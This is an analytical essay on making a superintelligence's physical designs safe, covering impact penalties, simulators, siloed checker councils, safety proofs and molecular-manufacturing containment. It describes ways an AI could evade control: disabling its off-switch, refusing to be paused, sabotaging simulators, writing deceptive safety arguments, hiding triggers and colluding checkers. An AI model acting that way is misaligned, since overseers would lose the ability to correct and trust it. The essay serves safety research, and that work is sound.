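Switching off an AI may not stop the things it has already made. In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky imagines someone switching off an AI while its self-copying nanomachines are painting a car. The nanomachines may carry on. A proper abort would make all of them, including the copies, quietly destroy themselves, so that the unfinished job and the abort together leave the world almost unchanged. The AI has to plan for this from the start, because people would struggle to add a self-destruct mechanism to machines that have already spread.

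Cutting the power isn't always a safe way to stop a physical process. A nuclear reactor keeps giving off heat after its chain reaction ends, so its operators have to keep cooling it. The chip machine might contain hot metal or reactive gas that also needs managing after the power is cut. For each stage of the job, the staff would need to know how to bring the machine to a safe state and how long that would take. If they had already sent chips to customers, they would also have to recall them.

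An untrustworthy system could also design an abort mechanism that fails when the staff need it. A shutdown method that they understand and control would be better. For example, they could require the machine to run on an ingredient that only they can supply, and withhold it if something went wrong. They would still have to be sure that the machine couldn't use a substitute, which is hard to establish for a design they don't understand.

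*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes a system whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would put barriers in the way of shutdown and remove them once the system had finished a useful task. One advantage is that shutdown is easier to define than most goals. But a system with this goal might take extreme steps to stay off. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* gives the example of an AI that builds another AI to take over all the matter in the universe, so that nobody can switch the first one back on. Even a system that shut down harmlessly could leave a dangerous machine running.

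### The strawberry task

Yudkowsky gives a harder example than the cars. He imagines asking an AI to put two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, though not their molecules, on a plate and then do nothing else.

The copying is there to make the task difficult. Nobody knows how to duplicate a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would probably have to invent new technology. If it made the strawberries, that would show people can get a very capable AI to pursue a goal they choose. If it then did nothing else, that would suggest the AI accepts limits and correction from people, or that it understands very well what they mean by doing nothing.

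One critic on LessWrong argued that the test is unnatural and may distract people from easier goals. An AI that cared about people might fail it, because it would have to stand by while about 1.8 people died every second. The critic also expected AI systems to acquire their values in a similar way to people, and it would be very hard to raise a person whose main aim in life was to copy one strawberry. The habits that led an AI to make one strawberry would probably lead it to make another. The critic thought it would be far easier to build an AI that wants there to be lots of dogs.

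Another participant objected that "nothing else" has no clear boundary. The atoms for the strawberry have to come from somewhere, and even planning the work uses electricity. This participant preferred a test attributed to Steve Wozniak, in which a robot enters an unfamiliar home and makes coffee. People could easily see whether the robot had affected anything outside the home.

A defender of the strawberry task replied that people could put the materials in a room or, if necessary, a football stadium. "Nothing else" would then mean that the AI doesn't steer the wider world. The defender thought making coffee was too easy, because a much less intelligent robot could do it and people can follow every step. A person could even steer the robot by remote control. The strawberry task is closer to the jobs that some people would most want a superintelligence to do, because those jobs also need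 new technology that people can't easily check.

The defender is right that making coffee wouldn't reveal much about a superintelligence. But the critic mainly objects to an AI that cares about one strawberry and nothing else, and a laboratory only needs a system that will do one job and then stop, whatever else the system cares about.

The strawberry task is also better as a description of the AI people want than as a test of whether they have built it. An untrustworthy AI could pass the test and wait for a better opportunity to misbehave, just as it could behave well for a year on sealed computers.

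### Putting a number on side effects

Researchers have also tried to define "low impact" in a way a computer can calculate. *Towards a New Impact Measure* starts from the idea that an event is bad for people when it reduces their ability to achieve their goals. It then defines impact as any change in that ability, good or bad. By this definition, painting cars pink has a low impact because people can still do almost everything they could before, while turning the planet into paperclips has a high impact.

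Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, turned the idea into a formula. Designers give the AI a main task and a set of auxiliary goals, which it doesn't have to pursue. Before each action, it estimates how well it could achieve each auxiliary goal afterwards, and compares that with how well it could do so if it did nothing:

Penalty = |Q₁(action) − Q₁(nothing)| + … + |Qₙ(action) − Qₙ(nothing)|

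Score = R(action) − λ × Penalty ÷ Scale

R is the reward for the main task, and each Q is the AI's ability to achieve one of the *n* auxiliary goals. The vertical bars mean that gains and losses in ability both count toward the penalty. λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight. Scale is the sum of the Q values for doing nothing, and it keeps the result from depending on the units.

Suppose that a laboratory robot has to fetch a silicon wafer. The direct route earns a reward of 1 but knocks over a rack of glassware. A detour avoids the rack but takes longer, so it earns 0.9. Doing nothing earns 0. These invented numbers show how well the robot could achieve three auxiliary goals in each case:

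| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the glassware | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Keep the floor clean | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| Reach the charger | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Total change (the penalty) | 0 | 13 | 2 |

The scale is 30. With λ at 1, the direct route scores 1 − 13/30, about 0.57, and the detour scores 0.9 − 2/30, about 0.83. The robot takes the detour, although nobody told it to protect the glassware. With λ at zero, it would take the direct route and break the glass. With λ above 13.5, even the detour would score below zero, so the robot would stay where it was.

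Turner and colleagues count gains in the ability to achieve goals as well as losses, so the direct route is penalised for bringing the robot closer to its charger. They count gains because an AI that avoids being switched off becomes more able to achieve almost any goal. If only losses counted, it could hide from its operators without a penalty.

They tested the method in tiny simulated grid worlds, with auxiliary goals chosen at random. In one, five random goals were enough to keep the AI from pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck for good. Perhaps this worked because wrecking something tends to interfere with many goals at once, including goals nobody has thought of.

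Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then tried a much larger simulation called SafeLife, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The AI earned rewards for jobs such as removing red cells or creating grey ones. The researchers did not tell it to leave the green patterns alone, and they measured side effects by how much it had disturbed those patterns by the end.

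On the most chaotic of four tasks, the AI with the penalty earned 11 per cent more reward than an ordinary one and caused 61 per cent fewer side effects. It did less well on other tasks. When it had to remove red cells, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. On a task with many more green cells, it avoided 37 per cent of them but earned less reward than the ordinary AI. When the penalty was too strong, the AI stopped moving. The method also let the AI make damaging mistakes while it was still learning, which would be a serious weakness with real machines.

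*SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, called side effects a large and unsolved problem, and it remains unsolved. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on the same 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. The models did something unauthorised in 15.2 per cent of runs, and in 38.8 per cent of those where the request was ambiguous. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) found that coding agents completed more than 95 per cent of their tasks on average, but only 37 per cent without causing harm. Its tasks were designed to bring out this failure, so the figure doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work. None of these tasks was physical, but the results show that current AI models often finish a job without staying within its limits.

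*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language models and automatically adjusts its strength to hold harm near a chosen rate. The AI becomes more cautious after something has gone wrong. This suits mistakes people can recover from, but it can't protect them against a first mistake they can't undo.

The original formula also measures the AI's abilities, though people care more about their own. A superintelligence might still be able to do almost anything after an accident that left people helpless. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) measures human power instead, but this creates other unwanted incentives. For example, an AI that believed it was protecting people's power could see a pause as a threat to them, so it may sometimes refuse to let them pause it.

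### How the penalty can fail

An AI's behaviour depends heavily on the baseline it uses to measure its impact. If the baseline is the state of the world when the AI started, the AI may count every change as its own impact and try to prevent changes that would have happened without it. In one of the simulated worlds, a pallet was moving towards a person, and the AI was supposed to leave it alone. The version that used the starting state as its baseline blocked the pallet.

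Side effects can also be measured against the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. Without the robot, the vase would have broken, so an unbroken vase counts as a lasting side effect. The robot therefore saves the vase, collects its reward, and puts the vase back on the belt to break. The researchers avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the robot has saved the vase, doing nothing leaves it safe and incurs no penalty.

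Effects that arrive late are harder to deal with. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an AI that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Its only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. In their experiments, each step counts for 0.996 times as much as the one before, so staying on forever is worth 250 points (1 divided by 0.004). Disabling the switch now earns all 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the formula assumes that the AI will then pursue the goal as well as it can, and so will disable the switch at the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is about 250.

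To address this, the researchers had the AI predict what would happen if it did nothing for several steps in a row. A version that looked nine steps ahead left the switch alone. But it had a perfect model of its tiny world, and nobody has such a model of the real world. It would also have missed any harm that first appeared at the tenth step.

A part in the chip machine could start to leak poison after ten years. If each step were a day, and each day counted for 0.996 times as much as the day before, harm ten years away would count for less than a millionth of its full size (0.996^3,650). The staff could give later harm more weight, but they would still need a reliable forecast of what the machine will do in ten years. SafeLife couldn't reveal this weakness because it measured side effects when the task ended.

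### Whether a safe task is too weak to matter

Some people doubt that limits like these can help, because a task limited enough to be safe may achieve too little to be worth doing. As an extreme example, running a superintelligence in a sealed box at the bottom of the ocean and then burning the box unopened would be safe, but nobody would pay for it. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has suggested that an impact limit may be unable to do three things at once: avoid relying on human values, rule out every catastrophic plan, and leave the AI able to do something useful.

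There is some evidence on the other side. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows mathematically, in a simplified setting, that a very capable AI can cause catastrophe by pursuing an imperfect description of what people want. An AI with sufficiently limited abilities can use the same kind of description to improve on the present situation. So safe and useful limits can exist, at least in theory, though a laboratory would still have to find them. According to *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), keeping an AI close to human behaviour could hold back a superhuman system, but the AI would probably still perform somewhat better than humans.

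The Ginkgo project also shows that a tightly limited task can be worth doing, because GPT-5 helped beat the previous cost record while choosing only what went into tiny wells. A more capable system might find much better recipes within the same limits.

The objection is much stronger if "matter" means changing the balance of power. Some people want to use a superintelligence for a pivotal act, which would change the world enough to prevent others from deploying a catastrophic AI. Such an act must have far-reaching effects to succeed, so no definition of low impact could allow it without an exemption. People would then have to decide exactly what to exempt, as with the pink cars.

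A first task doesn't have to be decisive, though. Circuits with proofs of equivalence could give the staff faster computers whose behaviour they understand, and they could use those computers to check the next design more thoroughly. This wouldn't stop a rival laboratory, but it would help the staff judge something like the chip machine. They would have to finish the easier task first, which would delay the harder one.

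## Checking a design before anyone builds it

Yudkowsky thinks people can't check an AI's plan if the plan is powerful enough to change the course of the world. He argues that such a plan would have to use facts people don't know, since otherwise they could have thought of it themselves. Without those facts, they also couldn't work out everything the plan would do. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who studies the complete design of an air conditioner and still can't understand why the air comes out cold, because the cooling depends on physics that nobody had discovered yet.

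Christiano disagrees, writing in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field of research and development. When a reader asked for examples, he said that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and that physicists found it far easier to confirm general relativity than to come up with it. He also said that it is much easier to tell whether a graphics chip is good than to build one, at least for people who can run experiments on it. He thought the same was almost certainly true of a chip's design and manufacturing process, though he had less experience of those. The staff with the chip machine have a design and nothing to experiment on, so theirs is the case he had less experience of.

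John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, suggests in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* that this question accounts for most of the difference between his view of AI and Christiano's. People who side with Wentworth say that much of an expert's skill is knowing what to ask. Someone who can't program can see that software runs, but may never think to ask whether anyone will be able to repair it.

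Christiano's examples also mostly involve nature or honest colleagues. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found his honest mistake. Christiano granted that someone could design hardware that only looked useful, but he thought this would be harder than designing useful hardware. He also thought people could recognise a good argument against the fake more easily than anyone could make the fake. Jan Leike similarly argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people overlook many bugs in code but can confirm one fairly easily if a second AI model points to the line and gives an input that makes it fail.

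Christiano is right when people can test everything they care about, as with a mathematical proof or the yield of a protein recipe. Yudkowsky's view is stronger when people need to know that a thing does nothing beyond its intended job, because no finite set of tests covers every situation. The staff could measure a new chip's speed in an afternoon. But suppose the chip contained a circuit that changed its behaviour on receiving one particular 64-bit number. There are 2^64, or about 18 billion billion, such numbers, and trying a billion every second would take about 585 years. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, warn that someone could hide a trigger in an AI model so well that finding it would be as hard as breaking a code.

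The staff could avoid part of this problem by refusing the several hundred pages and requiring the superintelligence to produce something they can check. This may work even if checking whatever it happens to produce is hopeless. Similarly, mathematicians have proved that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, but a beginner can easily write a program that obviously stops.

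### Asking for a simulator

If the staff ask whether the chip machine is safe and the system answers "yes", they have nothing to test. Barstad suggests asking for a program that predicts how physical systems behave, and then using the program to examine the machine. The staff could do this in five steps:

1. They ask a copy of the system that has never seen the chip machine to write a general simulator, in code that people can read.
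2. They read the code and check that the physics in it makes sense.
3. They run the simulator on things whose behaviour they have already measured, such as pumps, furnaces and existing chip-making equipment. Some of these measurements should be unpublished, so that the system can't simply have copied the results into the code.
4. They enter the design of the chip machine, giving a range of values for anything they haven't measured exactly.
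5. The simulator returns the range of things that could happen, with a list of any strange behaviour that it can't rule out.

The last step is the most demanding. An ordinary simulator works out what follows from one exact set of conditions, and engineers run it many times with slightly different conditions. Suppose the chip machine fails dangerously in one in a million combinations of temperature and impurity. Ten thousand random runs would miss the failure 99 per cent of the time. In *Some comments regarding first uses of AGI outside of the digital realm*, Barstad asks for a program that analyses the whole range of conditions at once and either finds such a failure or shows that it couldn't rule one out.

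The staff can also ask a different copy of the system the original question and check whether its answer matches the simulator's. Barstad adds in *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?* that neither copy should have access to what the other was asked, since a copy with that information could tailor its answer.

A simulator that works well for pumps and furnaces might still fail on the chip machine, which may depend on effects that pumps and furnaces don't have. The simulator also has to leave out details. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, with about 2 billion atoms, was near the limit of what researchers could do. A gram of silicon has about ten trillion times as many atoms. If the untrusted system chooses which details to leave out, it could leave out the ones that matter.

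The AI could also write a simulator that is accurate about everything except the kind of machine it is trying to get people to build. To prevent this, Barstad proposes asking a system that knows as little as possible about our universe to write a program that writes simulators. Such a system would have little idea what to sabotage, but it might also know too little to produce a good simulator. Nobody has tried this approach.

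### Comparing siloed systems

Before any risky physical use, Barstad would like people to have a "council" of AI systems that are built in different ways and can't communicate with each other. The systems would answer the same questions and look for flaws in one another's work.

Suppose five such systems examine the chip machine, and each has a 20 per cent chance of missing a certain dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.03 per cent (0.2⁵), or about one in 3,000. Engineers use the same reasoning when they add backup parts. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that looks for obstacles with a camera, a radar and a laser sensor, which are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

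AI systems may well fail for the same reason. If they all learned physics from the same published measurements, for example, they would all inherit any error in them. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot that all five share. The chance that all of them miss it is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.0503

That is about 5 per cent, more than 150 times the earlier result. Extra checkers barely reduce it:

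| Number of checkers | All miss the flaw, if mistakes are independent | All miss the flaw, with a 5% chance of a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 5.03% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 5.00% |

Once the staff have a few checkers, making one of them more different from the rest helps more than adding another. But it is hard to know how different they are. The staff could plant known flaws in harmless designs and count how often all the checkers miss the same one. That would give a rough estimate, but only for the kinds of flaw the staff can think of, which are not the kinds they should worry about most.

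Superintelligent checkers might also overlook a flaw on purpose. Yudkowsky argues that superintelligent systems could cooperate without exchanging messages if each could work out how the others would reason. In his example, the designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could hide a new superintelligence in the design, written so that the checker can see it would give each of them half the universe. The checker has to read the design to do its job, so it would see the offer without a separate message. This is speculation, but it shows that disconnecting the systems from each other might not be enough to stop them from cooperating.

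Barstad suggests having the systems write small, specialised checking programs instead of judging the design directly. A program that only looks for leaking seals can't collude. The staff could also judge the evidence instead of counting votes. If one system in five claims to have found a flaw and gives evidence that people can confirm, as in Leike's example, the other four votes don't matter. Requiring evidence also protects the staff from a checker that raises false alarms to steer them towards a worse design. But it only works for flaws that people can understand once they are pointed out.

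### Proving that a design is safe

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a stronger standard than agreement, "guaranteed safe AI", in which people allow an AI system's output into the world only with a proof of safety or a calculated limit on the risk. This requires three components. A world model describes mathematically what the output would do. A safety specification defines which results are acceptable. A verifier checks that the output meets the specification in every case the world model allows.

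People can check the proof without trusting or understanding the system that produced the design. Finding the proof might take a superintelligence, but a program that checks proofs can be a few hundred lines long, which is short enough for people to read.

Suppose the chip machine uses a poisonous gas, and the staff specify that the air in the room must never contain more than 5 milligrams of it per cubic metre. The room holds 1,000 cubic metres of air. The machine's tank holds at most 2 grams of the gas, so even if all of it escapes, the air will contain 2 milligrams per cubic metre. This proves that the machine meets the specification, whatever happens inside it.

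But the proof assumes that the gas spreads evenly through the room. Someone standing beside the leak could breathe in far more than 5 milligrams per cubic metre. That person could be poisoned even though the arithmetic is correct, because the world model left out how gas spreads.

The specification can also be wrong. The staff can write rules about gas and temperature, but they can't list every harm, just as they couldn't with the pink cars. If they use a rough substitute for "harm", a very capable system may find a design that satisfies the substitute but still hurts people. John Maxwell raised this problem in his comment on Barstad's series, and doubted that people could safely let an unfriendly AI write a specification. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend starting with narrow rules, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that stop working outside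 a permitted area.

They also explain how to discount a proof when the world model might be wrong. If the model has at most a probability ε (epsilon) of being wrong at each step, a proof covering *n* steps should give people a confidence of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose each step is a day and the chip machine is meant to run for ten years, or 3,650 days. If the chance of error is one in 10,000 a day, the proof justifies only about 69 per cent confidence over the full ten years. If the chance is one in a million a day, it justifies 99.6 per cent. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited time, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping ready a backup that can bring everything to a safe state.

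The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple launched. According to Nora Ammann's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme originally set out to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields. In November 2025 it abandoned the next phase of its machine-learning research because, according to ARIA (2025), general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon acquire many of the necessary skills without a dedicated team.

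In 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* update named cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first applications. The revised thesis concentrates on mathematical tools and cybersecurity, which takes the programme further from cases like the chip machine. ARIA's stated reason for the change is the pace of AI, not any failure to prove things about physical systems. ARIA also reports that Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role, and Ammann now directs the programme.

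### Whether proofs carry over to the world

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the approach, objects that proofs are about symbols. Programs are made of symbols and machines are not, so he would expect proofs to do best in software. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a proof tool to look for bugs in its landing software. The proof didn't cover a short circuit, a faulty transistor or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis in which software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 per cent of the risk.

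He also asks how anyone would know that the physical machine matches the one in the proof. The chip machine would have thousands of parts, each slightly different from the drawing, and some might have defects. To compare them all with the design, the staff might have to take the machine apart and then prove that they had reassembled it correctly.

Biological effects are even harder to check. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells that people have to measure. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that proving biological safety would take something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He favours using AI to write software with proofs, but not as a substitute for other AI safety work.

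Some people object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that an AI able to carry out elaborate and dangerous plans reliably would need to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, good enough models must be possible too. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a system needs to predict only one route to a disaster to cause it, while a safety proof has to cover every route. A machine can also cause a disaster by accident, without anyone predicting it.

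Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that some of the limits are fundamental and that better engineering won't remove them. He reports that a simplified form of the problem in which a system checks the meaning of its own output is NP-complete. Nobody knows a method that quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem. Such results describe the hardest cases, which people can sometimes avoid by asking for designs that are easier to check.

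One reader defended Dalrymple and colleagues, saying that Dickson had attacked a more ambitious proposal than theirs. Proving that a synthesiser rejects sequences on a fixed list is a much smaller job than proving that no DNA sequence could ever hurt anyone, which would mean simulating whole human bodies for years. Another reader pointed out that chip designers already prove that small parts are correct, such as the circuit that divides one number by another, but test the whole chip by simulation.

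Because of Dickson's objection, no complete physical machine can be called "guaranteed." The objection is weaker against proofs about a single danger whose model is simple enough for people to check. For example, a machine can't turn two grams of gas into three, however clever it is, provided that it can't make more gas from something else.

### Choosing designs that people can predict

In passages from *Radical Abundance* that Barstad quotes, Drexler writes that a scientist has to explain nature as it is, but an engineer can choose which system to build and avoid any that nobody can predict. He recalls the director of a nanotechnology research centre objecting that the standard methods for modelling molecules were inaccurate. Drexler agreed that they weren't good enough for some questions in biology, but they were more than accurate enough for the rigid gears and bearings he had been studying.

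His point about the tap and the unpredictable swirls in its pipe also applies to machines the size of molecules. Heat makes every part of such a machine jiggle, and nobody can predict where a part will be at a given instant. Engineers can calculate how far it usually strays:

typical wobble = √(*kT* ÷ stiffness)

Here *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, the tip of a tiny atom-placing arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre typically strays by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in a diamond. If the arm misplaces an atom whenever its tip is off by at least 0.1 nanometres either way along a given line, that happens about once in a million placements. An arm twice as stiff would do it only about four times in a trillion, so the engineer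 can make these errors very rare without being able to predict the jiggling.

Even rare errors could matter, and a bound on them is reassuring only if the design doesn't amplify them. A machine that placed a trillion trillion atoms with the stiffer arm would misplace about four trillion, and its product would have to work despite those faults. A misplaced atom in a solid block is harmless, but one in the instructions of a machine that copies itself could appear in every later copy.

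Drexler also remarks that engineers built bridges long before anyone could calculate the forces in them. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to make the opposite point. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and better theory later cut the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. People could build bridges without the theory because they could survive the collapses and build again.

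The staff could apply Drexler's advice by setting limits before they see any design. They might allow only rigid parts, familiar materials and a small supply of energy, and reject any machine that they can't confirm in simulation will stay within those limits. Barstad also wants "multiple assurances", so that the machine stays safe even if people are wrong about one of them. Drexler adds that engineers enclose machines to keep out the unpredictable world, but problems still arise where a machine meets its surroundings, as when barnacles attach to a ship's hull.

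He was writing about engineers who want their machines to behave as predicted. An untrustworthy system might design a machine to behave differently, and could look for the one part where a tiny change has an enormous effect. The staff would need to work out the limits themselves or confirm them independently, because the system's assurance that some detail doesn't matter is very weak evidence.

### When the safety argument is wrong

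Suppose the staff do all this and calculate that the chip machine has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. That is the risk if their argument is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to include the chance that it isn't:

P(catastrophe) = P(sound) × P(catastrophe | sound) + P(flawed) × P(catastrophe | flawed)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "if the argument is". Say that the argument has a 0.1 per cent chance of being flawed, and that the machine would then have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe:

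0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times what the staff calculated. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. The total risk would hardly change if they refined the calculation until it gave one in a trillion, but it would fall to about one in a million if they searched for mistakes until the chance of a flaw was ten times smaller.

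The 1 per cent is the hardest number to defend, because it is the chance of a catastrophe if the staff's best argument is flawed. It could be much higher if the untrusted system wrote the argument. An honest mistake can occur whether a machine is safe or dangerous, but a system that wanted people to build a dangerous machine would write a flawed argument because the machine was dangerous. The 1 per cent might then become close to 100 per cent, and the total risk about one in 1,000.

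Physicists planning the first atomic bomb faced a decision of this kind. In 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb's heat would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The fusion would release more heat, which would fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon calculated that this wouldn't happen.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the reasoning in a 1946 report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a year after the first explosion. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The losses were always greater, even when they assumed that nitrogen fuses very easily, so any burning would die out. They still called further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

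In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project. By her account, he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe later disputed the story, saying that the calculations had shown ignition to be impossible and had never produced such odds.

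If anyone did use that threshold, the calculation alone couldn't have met it. Suppose again that a flawed argument would leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. To keep the total risk below three in a million, the physicists would have needed to be more than 99.97 per cent sure that their argument was sound, which is a lot to ask when they themselves wanted it tested further.

American bomb designers were right about the atmosphere, but they made a serious mistake in 1954. They expected a test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy, and it released 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would contribute almost nothing. The fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The mistake was in deciding which reactions to include, so more careful arithmetic wouldn't have helped. A simulator with the same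 list of reactions would have repeated it. So would five siloed systems that had learned from the same nuclear data, or a proof that used the list as its world model.

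## Building the first designs inside physical containment

A safety argument can contain an error that nobody notices until the machine is running, as the designers of Castle Bravo discovered. Containment can still protect people when that happens. It means using physical barriers and procedures to keep an experiment's products from affecting anything outside. Barstad would like people to build the first machines of a radically new kind behind such barriers. He is thinking mainly of atomically precise manufacturing, whose proponents have discussed how to contain it since the 1980s.

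### Whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible

Most factories shape matter in bulk, by cutting, melting or moulding it. An atomically precise factory would bring reactive molecules together in exact positions, so that they bond where the design requires. It would then join the resulting tiny parts into larger ones, up to objects people could pick up. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, estimates that a 10-kilogram factory could turn simple chemicals into 10 kilograms of products within hours. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy distinguishes this from most of what people call nanotechnology, such as work on carbon nanotubes, because those methods can't be programmed to make large objects. No such factory exists, and scientists disagree about whether anyone could build one.

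The best-known argument about it was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces their letters. Smalley had argued that a machine would need several tiny fingers to control the atoms in a reaction, that the fingers would be too fat to fit, and that the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that the machine would position whole molecules, whose own bonds would hold their atoms in place.

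Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually causes the wrong reaction. He thought precise chemistry required something like an enzyme, and the known enzymes work in water, where they can't make silicon or steel. Drexler thought a machine could prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until it needed them. If a reaction still went wrong, engineers could change the conditions or make something else. Smalley expected very few reactions to work reliably.

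Recent experiments give some support both to Smalley's claim that the wrong reaction is common and to Drexler's that people can sometimes prevent it by changing the conditions. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa placed pairs of carbon atoms on prepared silicon at 4 degrees above absolute zero, as they report in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. Each kind of step succeeded between 84 and 97 per cent of the time, and the largest pattern contained 18 carbon atoms. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, by their colleagues Blue, Morin and others (2026), reports that on bare silicon the same kind of molecular tool delivered its carbon in only 107 of 197 attempts. A tool redesigned to remove silicon atoms instead did so in all 163 attempts.

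These are the company's own results, and the teams include Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted the idea for decades. The patterns are also very far from being a machine. If each step has a 93 per cent chance of success, nine steps in a row will all succeed about half the time, and a hundred in a row will all succeed less than once in a thousand attempts.

*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) assesses Drexler's 1992 technical book. Rintamaki finds that the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, though the machines might be slower or weaker than Drexler calculated. He also finds very few relevant experiments. Motors, machines that build other machines, and the first object large enough to see are all still to come. Rintamaki is an enthusiast, and his review is unfinished, but he says he will doubt the last of these until he sees it himself. In a 2026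 update to *Nanotechnology* (1995), a sceptic who admired Drexler's first book in about 1990 wrote that molecular technology has developed along wetter, more chemical lines. The writer expects the powerful versions to resemble biology more than clockwork.

A superintelligence might settle the question or find another way to make very small machines. Either way, people would need a safe place to build the first ones.

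### The sealed assembler laboratory

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler called a machine that builds things by positioning molecules an assembler. He proposed that people experiment with assemblers inside a sealed assembler laboratory, a microscopic space that lets nothing out except information. A researcher could send in instructions and receive the results, and could even build something dangerous on purpose, because the dangerous thing would have no way out.

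In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler and two co-authors explained why small size makes containment easier. A micron is a thousandth of a millimetre. One cubic micron has room for millions of molecular components, so a few cubic microns would be enough for a large laboratory. A wall one centimetre thick is 10,000 times as thick as a one-micron device is long. For a person, the same ratio would give a wall about 17 kilometres thick. A spark of static electricity could also incinerate the device instantly.

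The book concludes that the wall would be as hard for the device to penetrate as kilometres of wall would be for a person. That depends on what the device can do. If it could remove its own length of wall every second, it would get through in less than three hours. To contain the device, the wall would have to resist whatever the device could do to it, or the spark would have to come before the device got through.

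The comparison also works only for very small things. The chip machine might be two metres long, and a wall in the same proportion would be 20 kilometres thick. The staff could ask for a microscopic version, but one might not exist, or it might behave differently from the full-sized machine.

The rule that only information may leave protects people from the device itself, but not from what they do with the information. If the tiny machine works perfectly and the staff receive a complete record of how it worked, they may build a large one outside, which could be the outcome an untrustworthy system was aiming for.

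### Making products that can't copy themselves

Drexler proposed that people could use some products outside sealed laboratories if they were built by limited assemblers, which could make only certain approved products and couldn't copy themselves. In the process the 1991 book describes, researchers would test experimental devices in sealed laboratories, and regulators would inspect any that people wanted to use outside. Limited assemblers could then make the approved devices cheaply and in large numbers, and those devices couldn't copy themselves either.

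Drexler later concluded that tiny self-copying machines were unnecessary even for manufacturing. In *Safe exponential manufacturing* (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that a factory could be highly productive without containing any machine that could move about, live on natural resources or evolve. They thought people could and should ban anything resembling a dangerous self-copying machine. They expected that building one would be difficult and bring little benefit, and they worried more about ordinary weapons made with the same technology. In his 2006 letter, Drexler called the tiny copying machines of his first book needlessly complex and inefficient.

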